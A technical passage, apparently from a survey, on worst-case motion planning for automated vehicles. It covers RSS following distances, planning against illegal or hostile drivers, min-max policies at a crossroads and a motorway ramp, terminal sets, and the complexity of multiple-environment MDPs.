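Comparing the positions where the two cars stop is enough. Because the front car brakes harder, it is the slower car after their speeds match, and the gap then shrinks until both have stopped.

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, RSS requires the rear car to make a *proper response*. It may not accelerate faster than $a$ during the response time, and afterwards it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't exceed $b_{\max}$ or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem-proving program to check the safety of RSS for motion along the lane. RSS also takes little computation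 in traffic, because the ego vehicle can calculate an acceleration limit for each other car separately and obey the strictest.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed numbers:

| Assumption | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 31.5 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

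A gap of 56.5 m takes 2.8 seconds to cover, more than the two seconds that many drivers learn to leave, and other drivers may well move into it. Assuming gentler braking by the front car would shorten the gap, but the ego vehicle could then hit the front car if it brakes harder than assumed. For example, if the ego vehicle keeps 56.5 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops 5 m earlier than the formula allows for, and in the worst case the ego vehicle hits it at about 23 km/h.

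Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model should include, such as a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but does not set the numbers. Two companies' cars can both meet the standard and keep quite different distances from the car ahead.

At junctions, RSS uses right of way. A car without priority is at a safe distance if it could accelerate through its response time, then brake, and still stop before the other car's route. With the numbers used above, the ego vehicle at 10 m/s needs 10 + 1 + 18 = 29 m. It is 30 m from the crossing area, so it has to prepare to stop almost at once. However, it may pull out if Car B has enough room to stop for it. Car B will be only 10 m from the junction when the ego vehicle arrives at constant speed, and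 it would also need 29 m to stop.

### Car B's forbidden left turn

The left turn the sign forbids matters if the ego vehicle plans to cross just behind Car B. Car B clears the ego vehicle's lane within about a second if it goes straight, but if it turns left, it slows for the corner and stays in that lane, directly ahead.

For reachable sets, the outcome depends on which rules the engineers have programmed. Pek's general rules do not include individual signs, so the turn stays in the set and the ego vehicle keeps clear of it, unless the map leaves the turn out. If the map does leave it out, the ego vehicle does not plan for the turn until Car B begins it. Pek's method then drops the broken rule for Car B and recalculates its set with looser limits, but by then the ego vehicle may be too close to avoid a crash and can only try to make it less severe.

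The Hamilton-Jacobi game does not exclude illegal paths. In it, the other driver will turn left, or drive straight at the ego vehicle, if that causes a collision. The forbidden turn therefore needs no special treatment, but the ego vehicle has to plan for such behavior from every driver. In a simulation by Leung and colleagues, the ego vehicle swerved away from a car that had only stayed in its own lane, because the two were driving side by side.

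Under RSS, a driver who cannot know another car's route must respond properly to all the possible ones. If the engineers count only legal routes as possible, RSS does not require the ego vehicle to leave room in advance for Car B's illegal left turn. Another RSS rule still requires the ego vehicle to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Once Car B is visibly turning left, the ego vehicle must therefore assume that Car B will continue its current motion, and must brake or steer around it.

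### Crashes with drivers who break the law

One objection to limits based on law is that they protect the ego vehicle from blame more than from harm. Pek writes that if a collision occurs, another road user must have broken the rules. That may settle the insurance claim, but it doesn't protect the passengers. Drivers also break rules often. Lin and colleagues left traffic rules out of one of their evaluations because many of the human drivers in the recorded data had violated them. The driver who hit the Cruise taxi was breaking two rules.

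No plan is safe without limits on how badly other drivers are assumed to behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars on all sides. If they all steer into it, it cannot escape, and the only way to rule out such a crash is to leave the car parked. Breşug likewise considers it impossible to guarantee that an automated vehicle will never be in an accident, since it shares the road with drivers it does not control.

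This reply shows that some limits are necessary, but not that the law should set them. Some illegal behaviours are common, such as driving at 60 km/h in a 50 zone, and some legal ones are rare, such as an emergency stop on an empty road. It is better to decide which behaviours to include by how often drivers do them and how much preparing for them would disrupt the ego vehicle's driving. Preparing for Car B's left turn might make the ego vehicle wait a second or two, which seems a small delay. Preparing for an oncoming car to cross the centre line would mean stopping for every oncoming car.

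Planners can also change the limits for individual drivers. Pek's method does this after a driver breaks a rule, and a later section describes planners that learn a driver's limits from behaviour. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) recommends assuming that others obey the law, to keep the predictions manageable, while watching for signs that someone will not. In the Cruise case, a planner could have measured the other car's speed and removed the speed cap for that car. It would have been harder to foresee that the driver would leave the turning lane.

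In some situations, a hostile driver could force a crash. Leung and colleagues suggest that the planner could score these situations by how severe the crash would be, rather than treat them all as equally forbidden. The ego vehicle would then choose a glancing collision at low speed over a violent one.

### Hostile for a short time

Another compromise is to assume that the other driver may behave as badly as physics allows, but only for a short first phase. RSS uses a version of this for two cars approaching each other in the same lane, assuming that both accelerate during the response time and then brake. If both travel at 10 m/s, with the numbers used above, each needs 29 m, so a gap of 58 m is safe. If the oncoming driver never braked, no distance would be enough, because the ego vehicle would still be in the way after stopping.

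A planner can treat Car B in the same way. Suppose its driver may accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s² for one second and then holds a steady speed. Car B would reach the crossing area after 3.0 seconds at the earliest and 6.3 seconds at the latest. After five seconds it could be anywhere between 32 and 68 m along the road, a stretch of 36 m, compared with 87.5 m if it could accelerate or brake for all five seconds. The one-second limit also gives the planner a time by which Car B will have passed, so it can schedule a crossing after about eight seconds. Without a limit on how long Car B may accelerate or brake, the planner could never count on the crossing area being free again.

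When the other car is faster than the ego vehicle, Leung and colleagues similarly propose solving the Hamilton-Jacobi game only for the expected length of the encounter. The guarantee would then hold only for that time.

If a plan assumes that another driver will be hostile for only a limited time, the ego vehicle may be left without a safe option when it replans. Suppose Car B's driver accelerates for one second, as the plan allows, and then keeps accelerating. Each new plan has to allow for another second of hostility, but the previous plan did not ensure that such a plan would exist. So the ego vehicle still needs a planned stop it can fall back on, like Pek's fail-safe trajectory. At the crossroads, it can keep this fallback until its last braking point.

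## Choosing a plan for the least favourable path

Once the planner has a list of paths and limits on how badly each driver may behave, it has to find the plan whose worst result is the least bad. It looks for each plan's worst result among the possible *scenarios*, each of which assigns one path to every nearby agent. At the crossroads, Car B is the only agent, so each of its paths is a scenario.

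Let $J(p,g)$ again be the cost of plan $p$ in scenario $g$, with a high cost for a collision and a smaller one for each second of delay. If $P$ contains the plans the ego vehicle can carry out and $G$ the listed scenarios, the worst-case plan is

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p\in P}\ \max_{g\in G}\ J(p,g).$$

The inner part finds the worst result of a single plan, and the outer part compares these worst results across plans. Engineers call this a *min-max* problem.

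Many planners use a safety form instead, which forbids collisions rather than pricing them. If $d(p,g,t)$ is the gap between the cars at time $t$, the planner accepts a plan only if

$$d(p,g,t) \ge d_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } g\in G \text{ and every } t,$$

and then takes the cheapest plan that remains. This is the same as giving collisions an infinite cost. The two forms part ways when no plan passes, because every plan then costs infinity and the safety form gives no reason to prefer a mild crash to a severe one. The safety form also leaves open how to rank the accepted plans. A planner can insist on avoiding collisions in every scenario and still choose among the safe plans by their average delay.

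### The worst case at the crossroads

Suppose Car B keeps to 10 m/s if it goes straight, so only its path is unknown. The crossing area is 8 m long and each car is 5 m long. The planner requires at least 1 second between one car leaving the area and the other entering it.

Car B's front reaches the area after 40 m and its rear leaves after 40 + 8 + 5 = 53 m, so on the straight path it occupies the area from 4.0 to 5.3 seconds. The ego vehicle must either be out by 3.0 seconds or stay out until 6.3 seconds. To get out it has to cover 30 + 8 + 5 = 43 m. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² from the start,

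$$10t + t^2 = 43 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 3.25 \text{ s},$$

which is a quarter of a second too late. The earliest safe entry is therefore at 6.3 seconds. The ego vehicle can manage this without stopping, by braking at 2 m/s² to about 2.6 m/s and rolling up to the junction.

If the ego vehicle knew that Car B would turn right, it could hold its speed and enter at 3.0 seconds. Without that knowledge, it loses 3.3 seconds when Car B turns right, but no time when Car B goes straight, because it would have to wait anyway.

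### No path is worst for every plan

If the planner considered only Car B's two legal paths, it could ignore the harmless right turn and prepare for the straight path alone. That is no longer enough once it also considers the left turn that the sign forbids. To turn left, Car B has to slow to about 4 m/s. If it brakes evenly over the 40 m, it reaches the junction after 5.7 seconds and then moves slowly into the lane the ego vehicle is heading for.

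| Ego vehicle's plan | Car B goes straight | Car B turns right | Car B turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 10 m/s, in the area from 3.0 to 4.3 s | Both in the area at 4.0 s | No conflict | Out 1.4 s before Car B arrives |
| Slow down, enter at 6.3 s | Enters 1.0 s after Car B leaves | No conflict | Both in the junction at 6.3 s |
| Wait until Car B has left the junction | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict |

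The straight path is worst for a driver who holds speed, and the left turn is worst for one who pulls in behind.

The same problem can arise from legal behaviour on a motorway ramp. Suppose the ego vehicle is on the ramp and Car C is on the main road, both travelling at 15 m/s and 80 m from the point where the lanes join. Car C's path is certain, but its driver may make room by slowing at 2 m/s² or close the gap by speeding up at 2 m/s². After 4 seconds Car C will have covered 44 m in the first case and 76 m in the second, so the planner needs two entries for the same path.

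| Ego vehicle's plan | Distance covered in 4 s | If Car C makes room | If Car C closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up at 2 m/s² | 76 m | 32 m ahead | Side by side |
| Slow at 2 m/s² | 44 m | Side by side | 32 m behind |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 28 m | 16 m behind | 48 m behind |

The planner has to compare all plans against all scenarios, because the worst-case plan may not be the best plan for any single scenario. Suppose the planner treats Car C closing the gap as "the most conservative scenario" and plans only for that. Slowing gently looks sufficient, but if Car C slows down too, the ego vehicle ends up beside it. If the planner instead assumes that Car C will slow down, it speeds up, and it meets Car C if Car C speeds up too. Hard braking is the only plan in the table that keeps the cars apart in both scenarios, although nobody who knew Car C's intention would choose it.

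Cruise control has a milder version of this problem. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) computes a following car's safe states once assuming the car in front brakes fully and once assuming it accelerates fully.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract example with two hidden starting states. One action is ideal in the first state and useless in the second, and another is the reverse, so committing to either guarantees nothing. Tossing a coin between two further actions guarantees an expected 0.75 out of 1, although neither is the best choice in either state. The coin helps because the opponent has to fix the starting state before the toss. It does not help with the safety form, because if two plans each lead to a collision in some scenario, choosing between them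 at random still leaves a chance of a collision.

### Fixed movements or a policy

The ramp table assumes that the ego vehicle settles all four seconds of its movement at the start. A real car watches Car C while it drives. The planner can therefore choose a policy instead of a fixed sequence of movements:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g\in G}\ J(\pi,g).$$

A fixed sequence of actions is a policy that ignores what the car sees, so the best policy's worst case is never worse than the best fixed sequence's, and it is often better.

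On the ramp, the ego vehicle could hold 15 m/s for one second. By then Car C's speed has changed by 2 m/s, which shows whether its driver is making room or closing the gap. For the remaining three seconds, the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² if Car C has slowed down, or brakes at 2 m/s² if it has sped up. It ends 25 m ahead of Car C in the first case and 25 m behind in the second. The best fixed sequence in the table guaranteed only 16 m and brought the ego vehicle to a complete stop.

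At the crossroads, a policy does not improve the worst case, because if Car B goes straight, the ego vehicle cannot enter before 6.3 seconds however closely it watches Car B. A policy can still save time when Car B turns right, but this does not lower the worst-case cost. To account for the saving, a planner needs a second criterion, such as average delay.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early min-max controllers optimized one fixed sequence of actions against every possible disturbance, even though they replanned as new measurements came in. Because the plans didn't account for this replanning, the controllers were too cautious and often found no acceptable plan. Later versions plan a tree of responses (see the section on branching plans).

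### A path that stays fixed or one that can change

The policy on the ramp assumes that Car C's first second of motion reliably shows what its driver will do next. If the driver slows for one second and then speeds up at 2 m/s², Car C covers 62 m in four seconds, while an ego vehicle that has committed to going first covers 69 m. Each car is 5 m long, so the gap between their bumpers is only 2 m.

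Whether the planner must prepare for this depends on what it assumes about hidden intentions. It can assume that the path is unknown but fixed from the start, or that the driver may choose again at every step. In the second case the worst case runs over sequences of paths. These include all the sequences in which the path never changes, so the worst-case cost can only stay the same or rise:

$$\min_\pi \max_{g} J(\pi;\,g,g,g,\dots)\ \le\ \min_\pi \max_{g_0,g_1,\dots} J(\pi;\,g_0,g_1,g_2,\dots).$$

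Brice and colleagues study the fixed case, where an opponent picks one environment before the start and cannot change it. They note that letting the opponent choose again at each step can be needlessly conservative. Raskin and Sankur (2018) explain why in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. If the opponent's choices at different steps are independent, what the decision-maker has seen doesn't help predict what comes next, so learning is useless. Raskin and Sankur look for a single strategy that meets its target in every environment, which is computationally hard even with two environments.

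Zheng and colleagues point out that a nearby driver's intent may shift abruptly, for reasons the ego vehicle cannot influence or forecast. Physics limits when this can happen. At 10 m/s, Car B needs 10.5 m to slow to 4 m/s by braking at 4 m/s². Once it is closer to the corner than that and has not slowed, it can no longer turn right, and the planner can treat the straight path as settled. But if Car B has slowed to 4 m/s, it can still drive straight across until it has steered out of the lane. Evidence that Car B is going straight can therefore become conclusive earlier than evidence that it is turning, and the ego vehicle needs evidence of a turn in order to go first.

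Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, tested a cautious planner that optimizes one fixed sequence of movements and allows for any acceleration within the other car's limits at every step. In 600 simulated ramp merges, half with a driver who yields and half with one who does not, it merged in front of the other car in 1.0 percent of runs and took 5.85 seconds on average. A planner that inferred the driver's style merged in front in 43.0 percent of runs and took 4.65 seconds. Neither caused a collision.

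The worst-case objective accounts for only part of this difference. Qi and colleagues also tested a planner that averaged over many possible movements of the other car but ignored how drivers respond to the ego vehicle. It merged in front in only 4.6 percent of runs, and adding a model of those responses raised the figure to 24.6 percent. The simulated drivers followed the same kind of model that the better planners used, so these planners may do less well around real drivers.

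### The pedestrian and the adversary

In *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments*, Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli (2012) solved both the average-case and the worst-case problem for a vehicle and a pedestrian. They model the vehicle as an MDP, with actions to choose from. They model the pedestrian as a *Markov chain*, which has states and transition probabilities but no actions, because the vehicle does not control the pedestrian. The software holds several candidate chains, one for each *mode* of behaviour, which differ only in their transition probabilities. At every step the vehicle sees where the pedestrian is, but not which chain the pedestrian is following.

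The goal is a *specification*, a statement about the whole drive written in a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the pedestrian example, the specification requires the vehicle to reach the end of the road without hitting the pedestrian on the way. A policy's score is its probability of meeting the specification, rather than a total of rewards.

For the average case, the program mixes the chains according to its belief. If $b_i$ is the probability of mode $i$, the pedestrian moves from state $s$ to $s'$ with probability

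$$\sum_i b_i\,P_i(s,s').$$

The result is an ordinary MDP whose state includes the belief. For the worst case, Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli define an *adversarial MDP*, which has a second player. At each step the controller picks an action $\alpha$ and the adversary picks a mode $\beta$. The adversary may switch modes during the drive, but only to one that the belief has not ruled out. The program sets the value $x_s$ to 1 in the states that fulfil the specification and to 0 elsewhere. For all the other states it then repeats

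$$x_s \leftarrow \max_{\alpha}\ \min_{\beta}\ \sum_{t} P(s,\alpha,\beta,t)\,x_t$$

until the values settle. The final $x_s$ is the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee from state $s$.

In the paper's example, the road has nine cells. The vehicle starts in the first and has to reach the last, and it can accelerate or decelerate. The pedestrian starts one cell ahead on the left side and either stays there or crosses. The paper describes staying and crossing as equally likely at the start, but its numbers give staying a probability of 0.6. This rises by 0.1 with each step the pedestrian remains on the left, up to 0.8. Once the pedestrian steps into the road, crossing becomes certain.

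| | Average-case policy | Worst-case policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.9454 | 0.9033 |
| Starts accelerating, in one simulated run | Step 3 | Step 2 |
| Reaches the end, in that run | Step 7 | Step 5 |
| Computing time | 3.17 s | 3.44 s |

The first probability is correct only if the belief is right. The second is about four percentage points lower, but it is a minimum that holds whichever modes the adversary picks and however often it switches.

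The worst-case policy is bolder than the average-case policy. The average-case policy decelerates for as long as the vehicle is behind a pedestrian who has not crossed. The worst-case policy also accelerates in two situations where the pedestrian is still ahead. The specification probably explains this. Under the averaged probabilities, the pedestrian is certain to cross eventually, so waiting works. The adversary, however, can keep the pedestrian on the pavement forever, and a vehicle that waits forever fails because it never reaches the end. Worst-case planning makes a car hesitant only if arriving late or never counts as a less serious failure than a collision, and this specification counts them equally.

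The worst-case calculation uses the belief only to determine which modes have a probability above zero, so the program can replace the belief with a *consistent set*, the modes that the pedestrian's movements have not yet ruled out. While the pedestrian is on the left side, the set contains both modes. Once the pedestrian steps into the road, it contains only crossing.

### Which side commits first

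Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli prove that the guaranteed probability is the same whether the controller and the adversary take turns or both fix their complete policies before the drive. Committing to a policy early doesn't lower the guarantee because the policy already contains a response to every situation that may come up. A fixed sequence of movements has no such responses, so committing to one early can lower the guarantee considerably, as on the ramp.

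Their result does not mean that the order never matters. In both versions the controller commits first and the adversary chooses with that commitment in view. Letting the other side commit first is a different problem, and an easier one:

$$\max_{g}\ \min_{p}\ J(p,g)\ \le\ \min_{p}\ \max_{g}\ J(p,g).$$

In the ramp table, a planner that knew Car C's choice could guarantee a separation of at least 32 m, while one that has to commit first can guarantee only 16 m. The ego vehicle does not know the choice, so it has to use the right-hand side. The left-hand side gives the separation it could guarantee if drivers announced their intentions.

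*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small game in which the order of play makes a large difference. The decision-maker chooses between two actions, and an opponent sets a probability that affects the reward. If the opponent sees the action first, it sets a low probability against one action and a high one against the other, and the decision-maker gets 30 either way. If the opponent must set the probability first, its best choice is 0.5, and the decision-maker gets 150.

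In a second game, the guaranteed reward is 66⅔ against an opponent who fixes its probabilities at the start and 65½ against one who may reset them at every step, so the freedom to switch matters little here. It would not matter at all in a standard class of problems where the decision-maker sees the full state and the opponent chooses separately for each state and action. In those problems, the decision-maker can ignore the past, and the opponent has no reason to change its choice. With hidden information, the decision-maker relies on what it has seen, and an opponent who can switch exploits that.

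The easier order, in which the ego vehicle responds to a path it already knows, is useful in testing. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) searches for the most damaging trajectory of a vehicle behind an obstruction, judging each trajectory by the ego vehicle's best response to it. A trajectory that would hit the ego vehicle on its original plan may be harmless if light braking avoids it, while a less obvious one may remain disruptive whatever the ego vehicle does. In six of eight recorded traffic scenes, the search found a hidden vehicle that would have hit the ego vehicle on its original plan but could have been avoided. In the other two, it found no legal trajectory that led to a collision. These results do not show that a real car could avoid the hidden vehicle, because it would not know the trajectory in advance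 and would see the vehicle only when it emerged.

### Where a safe plan has to end

A plan covers only a few seconds, and one that is safe in every scenario for that long can still leave the car with no safe option afterwards. Suppose the planner at the crossroads looks only 2 seconds ahead. Holding 10 m/s passes the safety check at the start, because after 2 seconds neither car has reached the crossing area. It passes at each replanning until the 2-second horizon includes Car B's arrival at 4.0 seconds. By then the ego vehicle is 10 m from the area and needs 12.5 m to stop. If it brakes, it stops 2.5 m inside the area while Car B is driving through. If it accelerates, it leaves the area 0.07 seconds before Car B arrives, less than the required 1 second.

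To avoid this, planners require every plan to end in a *terminal set* $X_f$. From any state in this set, the vehicle has an action that keeps it safe and inside the set, whichever listed scenario occurs, so it can remain there safely for as long as necessary. A vehicle stopped before the yield sign is in such a state, but one stopped in the crossing area is not.

Suppose the planner has found a safe plan that ends in $X_f$, and the ego vehicle carries out its first step. The rest of the plan is still safe, and because it ends in $X_f$, the planner can add one more safe step that stays there. This extended plan is available at the next replanning, though the planner may find a better one. The same argument applies at every later replanning. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*, and *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) proves it for a vehicle among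 uncertain obstacles. Pek's fail-safe trajectories use the same idea.

The argument also requires that each new prediction include only possibilities the last plan already covered. The planner can safely remove a path from the list, since a plan that was safe for three paths is safe for any two of them. But if it drops Car B's straight path because the car has slowed a little, then restores it a second later, the ego vehicle may already be too close to stop.

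The terminal set relies on assumptions about what happens after the planned period. *CIAO* (2020), a planning method for robots in predictable surroundings, assumes that the robot can stay stopped in its final position indefinitely, as a car can on a shoulder or in a parking spot. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses controlled braking as the fallback and assumes that drivers will not deliberately make the final state unsafe after the plan ends. That assumption matters far more when a car stops in a motorway lane than when it stops at a yield sign.

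A plan can end safely with the car still moving. Zheng and colleagues describe a merging planner with two separate terminal sets, one for driving ahead of the other car and one for driving behind it. A plan may end in either set but not alongside the other car, where a small change of speed by either car could cause a crash.

At the crossroads, the worst-case plan meets the condition comfortably. The ego vehicle approaches the junction at 2.6 m/s and can stop within a metre, so it can still decide to stop at the sign until about 6.0 seconds. If car B goes straight at a steady speed, it leaves the area at 5.3 seconds. If car B slows down and is still in the way, the ego vehicle stops.

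## How hidden paths enlarge the planning problem

At the crossroads, Car B is the only other agent, and its few paths fit in a small table. A planner that computes a policy in advance must choose an action for every situation that can arise, and the number of situations grows very quickly with the number of cars.

Suppose the software divides the road into 50 positions and distinguishes 8 speeds. Each car then has 50 × 8 = 400 possible states, and the ego vehicle and Car B together have 400 × 400 = 160,000. If Car B also has three possible paths, there are 480,000. Every further car of this kind multiplies the total by 400 × 3 = 1,200. With $n$ agents and $k$ paths each, the number of states is

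$$N = 400 \times (400\,k)^n.$$

| Agents | Positions and speeds only | With three paths per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 480,000 |
| 2 | 64 million | 576 million |
| 3 | 25.6 billion | 691 billion |

Most of this growth comes from adding cars. With three agents, the paths multiply the total by 27, while the agents' positions and speeds multiply it by 64 million. Even if every driver's intention were known, the planner would still have 25.6 billion states. Storing a four-byte number for each of four actions in every state would take about 8 megabytes for one agent with three paths and about 11 terabytes for three such agents.

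### What a policy can depend on

Three paths only triple the number of states, but hiding which one Car B will take also changes the kind of problem. If the planner could see Car B's path, the 480,000 states would form an ordinary MDP, and the ego vehicle could look up the best action for its current state. Because the planner sees only positions and speeds, its choice has to depend on what Car B has done so far.

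The planner cannot store an action for every history, because the number of histories multiplies at each step. A belief condenses the history, but it can take infinitely many values. Even with each probability rounded to the nearest tenth, three paths allow 66 beliefs, and there are 10.6 million combinations of belief, positions and speeds.

A worst-case planner can use the consistent set instead. Three paths have seven non-empty subsets (all three paths, three pairs and three single paths), so the planner must solve 7 × 160,000 = 1.12 million situations. With more cars, it can keep one set per car, which gives 49 combinations of sets for two cars and 343 for three.

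The planner can track each car's possible paths separately only if each car's movements are evidence about its own path alone. If a driver behind Car B brakes because Car B is signalling, and the ego vehicle cannot see the signal, the braking is also evidence about Car B's path. The planner then has to keep a set of scenarios, each of which assigns a path to every car. Three cars with three possible paths each give 27 scenarios, which have about 134 million non-empty subsets.

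If drivers never switch paths, the consistent set can only shrink, so the planner can solve the smaller sets first. It starts with the three problems in which Car B's path is known. Then it solves the three pairs, where ruling out one path leaves a problem it has already solved. Finally, it solves the full set. If drivers may switch paths, a path that was ruled out can return, and this order no longer works.

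### Checking cars one at a time

The planner can avoid the whole product if it already has a complete trajectory for the ego vehicle and only wants to know whether it is safe. A collision always involves a particular car on a particular path, and the paths of cars that don't affect that car are irrelevant to it. Let $d_i(p, g_i, t)$ be the gap between the ego vehicle and agent $i$ at time $t$ when the agent takes path $g_i$. Then

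$$\min_i d_i(p,g_i,t) \ge d_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ in every scenario}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d_i(p,g_i,t) \ge d_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and every path } g_i.$$

Checking a trajectory against each car separately takes $n \times k$ checks for $n$ cars with $k$ possible paths each, instead of the $k^n$ needed to check every combination of paths. With eight cars and three paths each, that is 24 checks instead of 6,561. A planner with a hundred candidate trajectories needs 2,400. Costs that are summed over the cars can also be handled one car at a time, because the worst total for a fixed trajectory is the sum of the worst costs for the individual cars.

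The shortcut still works if the other drivers react to the ego vehicle but not to one another, because the software can then simulate each driver's response to the proposed trajectory separately.

Checking each agent's possible paths separately fails when agents react to one another. Suppose a pedestrian may step onto a crossing between Car B and the junction. If the pedestrian does, Car B has to stop, and the ego vehicle could drive across in front of it. Separate checks miss this opportunity because they still include a Car B that drives straight through while the pedestrian is in the road. This mistake only delays the ego vehicle. A more serious one occurs if the software lists a following car's paths on the assumption that Car B keeps its speed, because the list may leave out the follower swerving around Car B when it brakes. To stay safe, each agent's list has to include everything the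 agent might do in response to the others, which makes the plan more cautious.

The shortcut also fails when the ego vehicle's plan depends on what it learns. Suppose Car D approaches the crossroads from the right, and the ego vehicle's policy is to cross if Cars B and D both turn off and to wait otherwise. Car D's path now affects whether the ego vehicle is in the junction when Car B arrives, so the software cannot evaluate the policy against Car B alone. If each car has three possible paths, the software has to check all nine combinations.

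Some planners check single actions against each agent, rather than complete trajectories. Bouton and colleagues did this for a junction with one car and one pedestrian. They worked out which actions were acceptable with only the car present and which were acceptable with only the pedestrian present, and the ego vehicle chose from the actions acceptable in both cases. If there were none, it braked hard, which was always safe in their scenario. They call this method suboptimal because it ignores how the car and the pedestrian respond to each other.

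Checking an action against each road user separately can also miss a danger that checking a complete trajectory would catch. Holding speed may be acceptable with only the car present, because the ego vehicle can still accelerate and get clear, and with only the pedestrian present, because it can still brake. If both are present, the ego vehicle cannot accelerate and brake at the same time.

### One policy for several environments

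A *multiple-environment MDP* models this kind of uncertainty. It has one set of states and one set of actions, but several transition functions, $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$. The same function applies throughout, and the decision-maker sees the state but not which function applies. Raskin and Sankur, who introduced the model, give the example of a treatment that must work for two groups of patients when doctors cannot tell which group a patient belongs to.

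At the crossroads, the states are the 160,000 combinations of position and speed, and each of Car B's paths is an environment. The planner looks for the policy with the best guaranteed probability of success:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{i}\ \Pr\nolimits_i^{\pi}(\text{success}).$$

With several cars, every scenario is an environment, so three cars with three paths each make 27.

Theorists classify such problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the description. They usually consider a problem manageable if some method solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any *NP-complete* problem. The same is true of *PSPACE-complete* problems, which are at least as hard and need only a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time. No program can solve an *undecidable*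 problem correctly in every case. These labels describe a problem's hardest cases, so a particular junction may still be easy.

Raskin and Sankur studied whether a single policy can work in two environments. Deciding whether some policy succeeds in both with certainty, or with a probability as close to 1 as desired, takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy reaches a lower target in both, such as 0.9, is NP-hard, even if no situation ever recurs. So a planner that must rule out collisions in both scenarios has an easier problem than one that allows a small risk in each. For POMDPs in general, many comparable questions about drives of unlimited length are undecidable.

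Chatterjee, Doyen, Raskin and Sankur (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, extended the results on certainty to any number of environments. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, but it remains polynomial if the number of environments is fixed. To stay safe with certainty, their method needs work proportional to at most

$$|S|^2 \cdot |A| \cdot 2^{k},$$

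where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $k$ the number of environments. The last factor is 8 for one car with three paths, 512 for two cars and 134 million for three. A finer grid is therefore affordable in a way that another car is not. The method works through shrinking sets of environments, as described above for the consistent set.

Certainty depends only on which movements are possible in each environment, not on how probable they are. Chatterjee and colleagues show that two environments with exactly the same possible movements can be treated as one. If a patient driver and a hurried driver could both use any acceleration within the same limits, listing them separately does not help a planner that requires certainty.

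A card game illustrates the difference between two kinds of evidence. In one version, a card is missing from a pack of 52. The player draws a card, looks at it, puts it back and shuffles, as many times as they like, then names the missing card. Each new card rules out one possibility for good, and after seeing 51 different cards the player knows the answer. In the other version, the pack contains one extra copy of some card, which the player must name. No draw rules anything out, so the player can only count which card comes up most often. More draws can bring the chance of a right answer as close to 1 as the player likes, but never to 1.

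If another car is too close to the corner and moving too fast to turn, the planner can remove the turn from the consistent set, which contains the paths that car could still be following. Slowing a little may suggest a turn, but it doesn't rule out any path, so the consistent set stays the same. The ego vehicle also has only 1.75 seconds before its last braking point, so it cannot keep collecting weak evidence until it is nearly sure which path the other car will take.

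The choice between a worst-case planner and one that uses a belief may seem to lead to two unrelated computations. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that they are closely connected. If $V(b)$ is the best average probability of success under an initial belief $b$, then

$$\max_{\pi}\min_i \Pr\nolimits_i^\pi(\text{success}) = \min_b V(b),$$

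or, strictly, the limits that the two sides can approach are equal. The worst-case guarantee is what a planner could achieve on average under the least favourable belief. In one of their examples, a pack holds two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player must name the doubled card after a single draw. Naming the card drawn wins with probability 2/3 whichever card is doubled. A player who thinks both equally likely also wins with probability 2/3, while one who gives three-to-one odds to one card can simply name that card and win with probability 3/4 on average.

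Software that plans with beliefs can therefore compute the worst-case guarantee by searching for the belief with the lowest value. However, a policy that is best for that belief does not always achieve the guarantee in every environment. The result also requires the path to stay fixed. Bordais and Raskin's method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which improves on the earlier doubly exponential bound but is still impractical for a car's computer.

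Those results allow drives of unlimited length, but a planner looks only a few seconds ahead. Fixing the number of steps makes every question decidable, but the problem can still be hard. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximizing expected reward over a fixed number of steps takes polynomial time in an ordinary MDP, which has one environment, but is PSPACE-complete when there are several possible environments. In theory, hiding the path therefore makes the problem harder than adding the same three values to a state the planner can see.

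Bovy and colleagues also show that the problem may become easier if nothing is random once the environment is known, because it is then at most NP-complete. A planner that assigns Car B one exact trajectory per path has this simpler problem, but it cannot represent a driver who varies in speed. Forbidding the planner to remember earlier observations can make a good policy harder to find. Even without randomness, finding the best policy that uses only the latest observation and the time belongs to a class of problems at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, and probably harder.

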